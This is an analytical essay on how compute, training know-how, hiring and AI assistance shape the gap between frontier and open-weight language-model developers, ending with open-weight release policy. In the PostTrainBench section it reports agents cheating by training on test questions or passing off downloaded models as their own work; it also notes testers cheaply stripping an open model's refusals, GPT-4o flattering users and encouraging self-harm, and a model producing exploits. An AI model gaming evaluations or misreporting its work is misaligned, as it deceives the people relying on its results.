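Here y is the share of questions a model gets right, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. β₀ is a constant, and c is training compute, calculated as 6ND. The other terms stand for different sources of performance:

- β log₁₀(c) is the effect of scale.
- δ is the same for every model released in the same period, so it captures methods that the whole field shares. The study has three periods of nine to twelve months.
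- ν is the same for every model from one developer. It covers anything that lets a company regularly get more from its compute, including good data, skilled engineers and teacher models.
- ε is whatever remains, and belongs to the individual model.

The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times more compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. Dividing any other effect by β converts it into an equivalent amount of compute. In the last period δ was 0.692 higher than in the first, which gives:

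M = 10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5

A model from the last period therefore did as well as an earlier one with 7.5 times the compute. The same conversion applied to ν gives each developer's efficiency compared with a group of small developers:

| Developer | Efficiency | Clearly different from small developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61× | Yes |
| Microsoft | 60.5× | Yes |
| 01.AI | 23× | Yes |
| xAI | 13× | No |
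| OpenAI | 10× | No |
| Anthropic | 9× | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7× | Yes |
| Google | 6× | Yes |
| Meta | 5× | Only weakly |
| DeepSeek | 2.3× | No |

The estimates for the leading closed labs are very rough. OpenAI's 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.2 to 550. Models from the same company also varied a great deal in efficiency. After allowing for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th.

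In the study's best-known result, compute explained 77 per cent of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the top-scoring model of the first period, and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5, the top-scoring model of the last. Mertens and colleagues conclude that scale drives performance at the frontier, and that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without better access to compute.

### A model with a tenth of the compute

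Suppose a model scores 60 per cent, which is log-odds of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. With a tenth of the compute, the log-odds fall by 0.789:

0.405 − 0.789 = −0.384, or a score of 40.5 per cent

If the developer then becomes 7.5 times more efficient, it gets back 0.789 × log₁₀(7.5) = 0.690:

−0.384 + 0.690 = 0.306, or a score of 57.6 per cent

Better methods thus restore 17 of the 19.5 points lost, but the whole field shared this gain. If the developer with more chips adopts the same methods, its score rises from 60 to 75 per cent and it is still 17 points ahead. As Ho argued for Epoch AI, a follower closes the gap only with an advantage the leader lacks.

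Extra compute seems to improve performance less among large models. For the 61 larger models from major developers, β was only 0.467. With that β, a tenth of the compute would take the 60 per cent model down to 48.5 per cent, and shared progress had the same effect as using 51 times as much compute, rather than 7.5 times. These figures describe models closer to the frontier, but the sample is small, and errors in the compute estimates for closed models could have lowered β. In this group, OpenAI's developer term was 0.29 higher than DeepSeek's, which is less than both the effect of ten times as much compute and the standard error of OpenAI's term.

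### What the 80 to 90 per cent measures

The 80 to 90 per cent that the main result attributes to compute is a share of a single model's performance, measured from a very low starting point, and not a share of the gap between one frontier lab and another. Both published figures fit a calculation that starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a three-millionth of what DeepSeek-V3 used. GPT-4.5 is almost ten orders of magnitude above that point in the study's data, so the contribution of everything other than compute looks small by comparison.

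Rivals are usually much closer in compute. A tenfold difference in compute corresponds to a difference of 0.79 in log-odds, while the developer effects for Microsoft and DeepSeek differ by 1.13. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in performance. Developer effects and shared progress together explained about 21 per cent, and the remaining 47 per cent was specific to individual models.

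The study also compares the first and last top models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. The best score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 per cent between them, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. According to the equation, compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while effects specific to the two models subtracted 1.3.

This calculation puts GPT-4.5's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 5,000 times as much as Llama's. OpenAI has not published the real figure. For large closed models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they describe as very uncertain. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes GPT-4.5 as another tenfold increase in pretraining. Outside estimates often put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have used about 2 × 10²⁶, a twentieth of the study's figure.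 With the same β, compute would then have added 1.9, about three-quarters of the gain, instead of 2.9. An overestimate would also help explain why GPT-4.5 looks so inefficient for an OpenAI model.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates and still found that scale mattered most. The top model in that version is DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2 per cent. But they put V3's compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the formula gives if it wrongly includes V3's inactive parameters. The correct figure is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, eighteen times lower.

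The correction greatly reduces the share of the improvement that compute explains. From Llama 2 70B to V3, the log-odds rose by 1.84, and the study attributes 1.5 of that to compute. But V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama, which at the same β accounts for 0.5, a little over a quarter of the gain. Most of the improvement must have come from better methods, better data or help from other models. The exact share is uncertain because correcting every mixture-of-experts model in the sample might also change β.

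### Compute that the study does not count

Distilling from teacher models inflates some of the developer terms. Microsoft's Phi models are small and score well, but Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) say in *Phi-4 Technical Report* that earlier ones "largely *distill*" GPT-4's abilities. The study counts the compute Microsoft used to train the Phi models but none of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, so it rates Microsoft as about six times more efficient than OpenAI. Copying doesn't fully explain the Phi models' performance, since Phi-4 did better than GPT-4 on science and mathematics questions.

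Nvidia's Minitron 4B provides a clearer example because its developers published the numbers. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, started with a model of 15.6 billion parameters and removed the parts that mattered least. They then retrained what was left to match the original model's probabilities:

Minitron: 6 × (4.2 × 10⁹) × (94 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

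Original model: 6 × (15.6 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP

The study counts only the first figure, which is about 300 times smaller than the second. Minitron is also its main example of falling compute requirements. An early Google model needed 10^23.1 FLOP to score 16.6 per cent, and Minitron scored 18 per cent with a fiftieth as much. If the compute used to train the original Nvidia model is included, Minitron took about six times as much as Google's model. Nvidia still saved money, because it already had the larger model and could make smaller ones cheaply. Muralidharan and colleagues put the saving for a family of three models at a factor of 1.8, far less than the factor of 61 for Nvidia in the regression.

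DeepSeek's low rating probably has the opposite cause. DeepSeek pretrained V3 at full size, so most of the compute behind it was the company's own, but the study counted eighteen times the actual amount. With the correct figure, V3 looks eighteen times more efficient. How much the company's overall rating of 2.3 would rise depends on its other models in the sample. The developer terms are therefore a poor way to rank developers' know-how.

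The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning. This made little difference to V3, whose post-training took 5,000 of its 2.788 million GPU-hours, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek then spent about 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, 3.75 per cent of the pretraining total. OpenAI used over ten times more compute for this stage in o3 than in o1. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including o1. When they included these models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

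The study's data end in March 2025, just as reinforcement learning was becoming a large part of training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, its next flagship, than GPT-4.5. The study's main result therefore describes a period when developers improved their best models mostly by enlarging pretraining. It is weaker evidence about the reasoning models and agents that open-weight developers are now trying to match.

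### Methods that work better at larger scale

The regression assumes that a better method multiplies everyone's compute by the same amount. Some methods help more in larger training runs, so a lab with more chips gains more from them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) identified such methods while trying to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

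Researchers first removed modern components from a small Transformer one at a time. Most saved less than a factor of two in compute. All the tested improvements together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, were equivalent to 7.9 times as much compute. Adding published estimates for other improvements, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

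Next they trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates from their curves that the Transformer's advantage was 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Thirty times more compute therefore made the advantage about four times larger, or about 2.6 times larger for every tenfold increase. Suppose one lab has ten times as much compute as another and both switch from LSTMs to Transformers. The leader's advantage, measured by the compute LSTMs would need to match each lab's results, grows from 10 times to about 26, even though both labs know the same thing.

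Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to about 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, and estimate a total gain of 3,360 times at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain comes from switching to Transformers and using the Chinchilla rule to balance model size against data.

The main weakness is that the experiments were small. The largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute. If so, a field with less compute might have found methods that work better at small scale. Mertens and colleagues found that β rose from 0.64 to 0.80 over time, but the change was not statistically significant.

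Both of the large gains came from published methods that open-weight developers already use. These developers can therefore understand a method fully and still get less from it because their training runs are smaller. They would also have more trouble discovering the next such method, because its benefit might barely show in a small test.

### Learning what works also takes chips

The study measures the compute in the run that produced each model. Companies spend most of their research compute elsewhere, on experiments, artificial training data and models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the split for three companies, using stock-market filings for the two Chinese ones:

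| Company and period | Research compute spending | Share on final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $190 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $110 million |

OpenAI thus spent about 24 times as much as Z.ai on work other than final runs, and about 41 times as much as MiniMax. The gap in useful calculations may be different, because these figures measure money and experiments often leave chips idle. A company learns from this work which data mixtures and training settings to use. When those lessons improve its models, the benefit appears in the regression as a developer effect, even though it came from spending on chips.

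If followers could copy most of what they need, they should be able to skip many experiments and put a larger share of their spending into final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent when its video models are excluded, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

Experiments are especially hard to avoid in reinforcement learning. Ai2's *Olmo 3* report (2025) says the theory of this stage is less developed than that of pretraining, so the team had to repeat each post-training stage with different settings. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, call the field "more art than science" and spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing methods. Even at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for an older chip, that would cost more than $800,000.

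Other discoveries take very little computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates that half could have been developed by teams limited to eight Nvidia H100 chips, about one server's worth. The compute behind the more demanding innovations has doubled each year. A small team can therefore still have good ideas, but will often need someone with a larger cluster to test whether they work at full size.

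### Why more of one does not replace the other

Mertens and colleagues' equation adds the effects of compute and efficiency together. By design, enough chips can make up for any lack of skill, and enough skill for any lack of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers the opposite extreme:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. With T = 4, raising A from 2 to 4 doubles capability from 8 to 16, but raising it further to 8 adds nothing. If T then rises to 8, capability is 32 with A = 4 and 64 with A = 8. Economists call compute and methods complements because each is worth more when a lab has plenty of the other. The formula is deliberately extreme, but parts of training do behave this way.

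Khatri and colleagues found one example in reinforcement learning. They describe a model's progress with a curve that levels off:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

In this formula, R is the share of test problems solved and R₀ is the share at the start. C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the amount at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. A is the ceiling that R approaches as training continues.

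Different methods had different ceilings. When Khatri and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, calculated the model's last layer with more precise numbers, the estimated ceiling on a set of mathematics problems rose from 0.52 to 0.61. By that estimate, a lab without this fix would never reach 0.55 by adding chips to the same run. The fix reduces the mismatch between the software that writes answers and the software that trains on them, which also caused problems at Microsoft and Zhipu. It came from a report by MiniMax, so an open-weight developer already had this know-how and had published it.

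Pretraining at full scale also takes skill that efficiency figures mostly don't measure. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports experiments with public data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a tiny amount of compute by current standards, better data helped as much as 12 times the compute, and better designs only as much as 3.7 times. Its explanation is that research on model design has mainly made larger runs possible, by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory. A design that keeps a large run from failing may therefore save no compute in a small one.

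Money for chips does not guarantee skill in training models. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months improved its flagships only through post-training. SemiAnalysis attributes this partly to "pretraining problems" that OpenAI has since fixed. Technical trouble was probably not the only reason, since OpenAI may also have preferred post-training for its quicker returns.

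A regression on released models is likely to understate this kind of skill. It leaves out costly models that were never released, like Llama 4 Behemoth. It also uses a fixed term for each developer, so it cannot capture what a company learns as its clusters grow. Some of that learning may appear in the results as a benefit of compute.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) reported that nine months of work on architecture, data and training methods had cut the compute needed to match Llama 4 Maverick more than tenfold. Meta estimated this from small models and a scaling law, and Maverick was a weak baseline. But Meta had plenty of chips before and after, so the gain came from learning to use them better. During that work, it also had researchers recruited from its rivals and far more chips for experiments than most open-weight developers have. An open-weight developer that obtained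 a frontier-sized cluster would probably also need months of experiments before it could use all of it well.

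## Whether hiring and AI assistance will remove the skill barrier

After Llama 4, Meta hired people who had trained better models elsewhere. If much of the skill needed to train models is tacit, hiring should be the quickest way to get it. A developer can also let its own staff learn by practice or, increasingly, have AI systems do work that used to need an expert.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

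DeepSeek mostly took the slower route of developing its own experts. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study from Stanford's Hoover Institution and Institute for Human-Centered AI, covered the 223 people credited on the company's five main papers from January 2024 to February 2025. It found career histories for 201 of them in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of researchers and their publications. Of these, 111 had only studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 49, or 24 per cent of the 201, had been at an American institution at some point, and 31 of those had stayed just one year.

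The list of American institutions is more informative than the totals. Google appears once, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do not appear. Time at a university may make someone a better scientist, but it doesn't teach them how a leading lab runs a large training job. The catalogue could have missed someone who worked at OpenAI without publishing, but it contains no evidence that DeepSeek got its training expertise from leading American labs.

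The data probably overstate foreign experience. The list also includes Pfizer, Amgen, a cancer centre and Boston Children's Hospital, where people who train language models are unlikely to have worked. OpenAlex has probably merged some of DeepSeek's authors with other researchers of the same name. If so, fewer than 49 have American experience.

The same flaw weakens the study's claim that DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than the press had said. Zegart and Johnston report that a typical DeepSeek author had 249 citations and a typical author with American experience had 565. A profile that wrongly includes a namesake's papers would show both more citations and more foreign addresses. The author lists also include people who labelled data or worked in business and compliance, about 47 of the 197 names on the V3 report.

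Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025) stresses that most of the DeepSeek researchers who trained in the United States went back to China. The sample almost guarantees this result, because it includes only people who worked for a Chinese company and leaves out researchers who stayed in America. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, says the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

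DeepSeek's skill more likely came from practice. Thirty-one people worked on all five papers and another 50 on four of them, so about 80 people had worked on several of the company's models in little more than a year. The laser builders Collins studied failed without help from someone who had already built one, but DeepSeek's staff could start from published methods, code and other developers' weights, and could practise on their own cluster.

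### Moves between developers

Leopold Aschenbrenner worried in 2024 that a Chinese lab might offer an American researcher $100 million. In 2025 Sam Altman said Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of that size. That summer Meta recruited from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and made Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, its chief scientist.

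The recruits' skills may explain part of the compute savings Meta reported for Muse Spark, the group's first model. But open-weight developers may not have gained much from the hiring. According to Epoch AI, by April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next generation of models closed and offer open versions "eventually".

Other people have brought experience to open-weight developers more directly, by joining them. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, which publishes some of its models. Luo Fuli, one of the 31 people on all five DeepSeek papers, joined Xiaomi in 2025 to work on its MiMo models. Her move may help explain how a phone maker trained a strong general model so quickly, and it required no contact with a closed lab.

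Researchers also move from open-weight developers to closed companies. At least two of Meta's recruits went back to OpenAI within weeks. Epoch AI notes that people leave OpenAI for Mistral, but also that many leave poorer labs and universities for richer ones. Since the closed companies pay more, hiring on the open market probably brings them at least as much skill as it takes away.

An employee can also take documents. The indictment Aschenbrenner quoted concerned Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who founded a start-up in China while still working at Google. The files Ding took described Google's AI chips and the software that links them into large clusters, all of which someone had already written down. Prosecutors charged Ding in 2024, before the start-up had shown whether it could use the files. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage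 and seven of stealing trade secrets.

### What AI agents can do in training

An AI system that could supply the missing judgement would make both hiring and practice less important. Early results were poor. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) drew 19 tasks from a public competition to train GPT-2, a small model, as quickly as possible. In each task, an AI agent received the script behind one record and had to reproduce the improvement that led to the next. Some agents also got a hint, which could be as detailed as a description in the style of a research paper. Even with detailed hints, the agents struggled to reproduce the improvements.

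In March 2026 Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, set a broader test. They gave each agent a small pretrained model, a benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip. The agent got no data, code or settings and had to find or write its own. The test covered four models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and seven benchmarks, and the official versions that the models' makers had post-trained supplied the human comparison:

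| What was tested | Average score |
|---|---|
| Official post-trained models | 51.1 |
| Best agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | 23.2 |
| Pretrained models with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Best open-weight agent (GLM-5) | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 as the agent | 10.3 |
| Pretrained models, untouched | 7.5 |

The best agent therefore closed about a third of the gap between the untouched models and the official ones. Much of that gain was easy to achieve. The average gives more weight to benchmarks on which official post-training adds least. With that weighting, about a third of the agent's gain came from function calling, in which a model must write a correctly formed request to another program. Another quarter came from a science test on which the trained models scored about 25 per cent, no better than guessing. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt, with no training, produced two-thirds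 as much improvement as the agent did.

Agents did beat the professionals on some narrow targets. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent on function calling, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. The agent had to raise only one score, while Google had to make a model that was good at many things, a job that usually takes thousands of chip-hours. Agents were also improving fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17.1 two months later.

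In one run, the missing skill was estimating how long training would take. Claude Opus 4.5 was teaching a model to write code and began with about 203,000 examples. After nearly six hours, more than half the time allowed, training was 38 per cent complete and needed another nine hours, which was more than remained. An experienced engineer would have timed a few steps first. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, found a missing configuration file and raised the model's score from zero to 37 per cent, for $4.62 in fees.

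Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, or by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own work. Rank and colleagues had another language model check for this. A team that relies on agents because it lacks expertise might not notice the cheating, and would then believe that its model was much better than it was.

*PostTrainBench* is weak evidence of how well agents can do reinforcement learning, because an agent can do well on tests like these by fine-tuning on examples. To fill that gap, Chen, Yang and colleagues built *Agent^2 RL-Bench*, a set of six tasks that require an agent to design and run a complete reinforcement learning system.

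### Newer models and METR's findings

Agents have since become much better at this kind of work. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a restricted version of the GPT-2 competition, then gave Claude Mythos 5.2 the same task. Mainly because of Mythos 5.2's result, METR judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on work with checkable answers. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

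*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported the length of task that AI models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. For public models, this length had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

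AI models did worse on tasks that could not be scored automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Owen, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reports early results from a separate Epoch AI test of innovation and concludes that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

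A program can measure how fast a script runs, so agents can learn to keep chips busy. Decisions about which small-scale improvements will still help in a three-month run are much harder to score, because the results arrive late and only a few times a year. In Cottier's GPT-3 example, inexperience made the project about four times as expensive. If agents kept the chips as busy as experts do but helped with nothing else, the project would still be 2.5 times as expensive, because of extra tests and failed runs.

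Two leading labs have reported quite different effects of AI assistance on their own work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the assessment found that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other labs' models are included.

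Google DeepMind saw no significant acceleration from AI assistance. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company attributed the model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

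Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, telling METR that it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic has commercial reasons to say this, but if it is right, its rivals still lack some knowledge that could be conveyed in a report.

### Two opposite predictions

One prediction is that AI assistance will shrink the skill barrier. For a few dollars, an agent that has read every published paper and logbook can tell a new team why its training error is jumping. Experts gain less because they already have this knowledge. Open-weight models can do some of this work too. GLM-5, released in February 2026, scored higher on *PostTrainBench* than the best Claude model of September 2025, but lower than the best Claude model of November 2025.

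The other prediction is that the leaders will gain most. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have stronger models than they release and run them with something like 10,000 times more compute than the public does. That number is for a lab compared with ordinary users. The compute gap between Anthropic and a company like Moonshot is far smaller, but it may still matter, because agents that can propose a hundred experiments are more useful to a lab with the chips to run them.

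METR's pilot experiment *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, a model about four months newer, and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's staff had a model of similar ability at least 105 days before the public got Fable 5. During that time, they may have had a similar advantage over outsiders on this kind of task, though perhaps not on research as a whole.

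Both predictions could come true for different goals. Agents could make it easy for a new team to match last year's frontier while the leaders move the frontier faster than before. The usual measure of lag could also hide what is happening. Suppose that a follower is six months behind, that both sides have been improving at the same pace, and that the leader then doubles its pace. If the follower's new pace is b times the old one, the gap in ability after a year, counted in months of progress at the old pace, is

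G = 6 + 12 × (2 − b)

The leader now covers two of those months every month, so the lag in calendar time is G / 2:

| Follower's pace (b) | Gap in ability after a year | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help from AI) | 18 | 9 months |
| 1.5 | 12 | 6 months |
| 2 (as much help as the leader) | 6 | 3 months |
| 2.5 | 0 | None |

In the second row the lag is still six months, but the gap in ability has doubled. So even if open-weight models still trail by the usual four to eight months at the end of 2027, AI assistance may not have helped both sides equally. The gap in scores on a broad index such as Epoch AI's, which was about 8 points in 2026, would be better evidence. A widening gap with a steady lag would support the second prediction, and a narrowing gap would support the first.

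Chips and distillation affect both numbers, so neither measures skill alone. A cleaner test would compare teams with similar chips. If AI supplies the missing judgement, teams that have never trained a large model should waste no more runs than experienced teams, and get about as good a model from the same compute. A study using METR's design could test this directly by giving beginners and experts the same assistant and the same training task. Any remaining gap in their results would measure what the assistant cannot supply.

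Researchers' pay is a cruder signal, but outsiders can see it. A company has little reason to offer tens of millions of dollars for a researcher's experience if a team of beginners with good agents can do the same work. If such offers continue through 2027, the companies closest to the evidence still consider that experience scarce.

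## What this means for rules on releasing model weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot take them back. In 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download over 3 million times a month. Users of an open-weight model can also switch off any filter that came with it and train away its refusals. Testers cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open model from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

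Some of these models can do real damage. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Similar attempts on Chrome failed.

How much a developer would achieve by withholding such a model depends on how soon attackers could get an equally capable one from somebody else. That delay is

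W = min(kᵢ + rᵢ)

where i stands for each other developer willing to publish an equal model. The time it needs to learn how is k, and the time it needs to get the chips and train the model is r. W is the time the fastest of them takes. Suppose an American company could follow in four months and a Chinese one in six. If the first developer withholds its weights, attackers wait four months. If an American law stops every American developer, they wait six. No American law can make them wait longer, because a national rule binds only its own developers.

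### Four cases

Past catch-up times suggest rough values for W:

| | Chips available | Chips scarce |
|---|---|---|
| **Know-how widespread** | 3 to 6 months | 4 months to 2 years |
| **Know-how rare** | 4 months to several years | 2 years or more |

If know-how is widespread and chips are available, a follower only has to train the model. Anson Ho estimates that a lab that already understands a rival's method needs about three months, and a long run on a modest cluster takes five or six. A delay of a few months helps browser makers, who now ship updates every week, but it helps much less against a threat that takes years to prepare for.

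If know-how is widespread but chips are scarce, the follower may have to wait until better methods make the model cheaper to train. Leopold Aschenbrenner's trend has compute efficiency improving by a factor of 3.2 a year, so a developer with 1/g of the necessary compute waits

t = log₁₀(g) / 0.5 years

A threefold shortage (g = 3) means a wait of about 11 months, and a tenfold shortage means two years. Followers can cut the wait by renting chips or training on rivals' outputs, which helps explain why open-weight models have lately trailed by only four to eight months.

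If know-how is rare and chips are plentiful, followers are delayed until they find the missing method, hire someone who knows it, or steal it. Methods that can be written down have not stayed exclusive for long. DeepSeek's R1, for example, matched o1-preview about four months after its release. Tacit skill could delay followers for years, as it seems to have done with the atomic bomb, but there is no such case yet among language models.

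GPT-3 in 2020 is the closest example of know-how and chips both being scarce. Meta shared a model of the same size with researchers 23 months later, and part of that delay came from a lack of interest. A rule against releasing weights would work best when both are scarce, because it would delay misuse the longest and regulators would have few companies to watch.

Which of these cases applies to a model changes as it ages. Enough developers can now match last year's frontier that withholding one more such model would delay the spread of its capabilities by a few months at most. Developers behind today's frontier mostly know how to train such models, but they are short of chips and probably lack some unpublished methods. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, attackers could therefore download a model that capable perhaps four to eight months earlier than they otherwise could.

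Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gives some idea of how useful such a delay can be. According to Fasano and colleagues, trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in the roughly five months before GLM-5.3 reached a similar level of hacking skill. This is Anthropic's account of its own programme, and vulnerabilities still have to be fixed after they are found.

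The delay also depends on every capable developer withholding its weights. If six companies could publish a model and each is 80 per cent likely to withhold it, independently of the others, the chance that all six do so is 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent.

Two recent releases show how little one company can achieve by withholding its weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 4 November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo reached about Fable 5's level on 1 December. If Moonshot had kept its weights private, a downloadable model at roughly Fable 5's level would still have appeared within four weeks. A model as strong as K3.1 Pro would have taken longer, since Ergo is weaker. A broad index may also miss differences in dangerous skills.

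### Giving people an ability and teaching them to build it

A release can give people a model's abilities and teach them how to make such a model. Weights mainly provide the abilities, so a criminal who downloads GLM-5.3 gets its hacking skill without learning how to train a model. Similarly, Bot Mutiny reports that Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a base model from Moonshot. Anysphere therefore did not have to pretrain the base model itself.

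Developers learn more about training from papers and code than from weights, as ByteDance's work with DeepSeek's published formula showed. A rule that covered only weights would not limit that learning, but restricting only papers would not stop anyone from running a dangerous model.

If many developers already know how to train frontier models, another technical report adds little, and the main reason to restrict a release is that the weights give the model's abilities to people who could never train one themselves. But when few developers have this know-how, the report may do more lasting damage than the weights, because it helps others build every later model of the same kind sooner.

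Developers can also try to remove a dangerous ability before release. Casper and colleagues describe studies in which filtering the pretraining text greatly reduced a model's knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons. One filter used less than 1 per cent of the compute needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Another team filtered data for gpt-oss and found the filtering ineffective. Hacking ability is harder to filter out, because a model that can find and repair software flaws knows much of what an attacker needs. Filtering protects the public only until another developer releases an unfiltered model of similar strength.

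### How current laws treat open weights

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit rules. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. It exempts developers from this requirement if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use under a free and open-source licence. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

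The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 55 requires developers of these models to test for such risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whether or not they publish the weights.

DeepSeek-V4 is almost exactly on the line. Its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and because the Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, another 3 per cent would put it over. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, according to 字母榜's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026), a Chinese technology commentary. It would cross the line after

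10²⁵ / (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens

That is 16 trillion, hardly more than the 15.5 trillion Moonshot used for K2, so K3 is probably over.

The Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can ask it to withdraw a model. Meta or Amazon has more to lose from these measures than a Chinese company with little European business. Withdrawing a model also does not delete the copies people have already downloaded.

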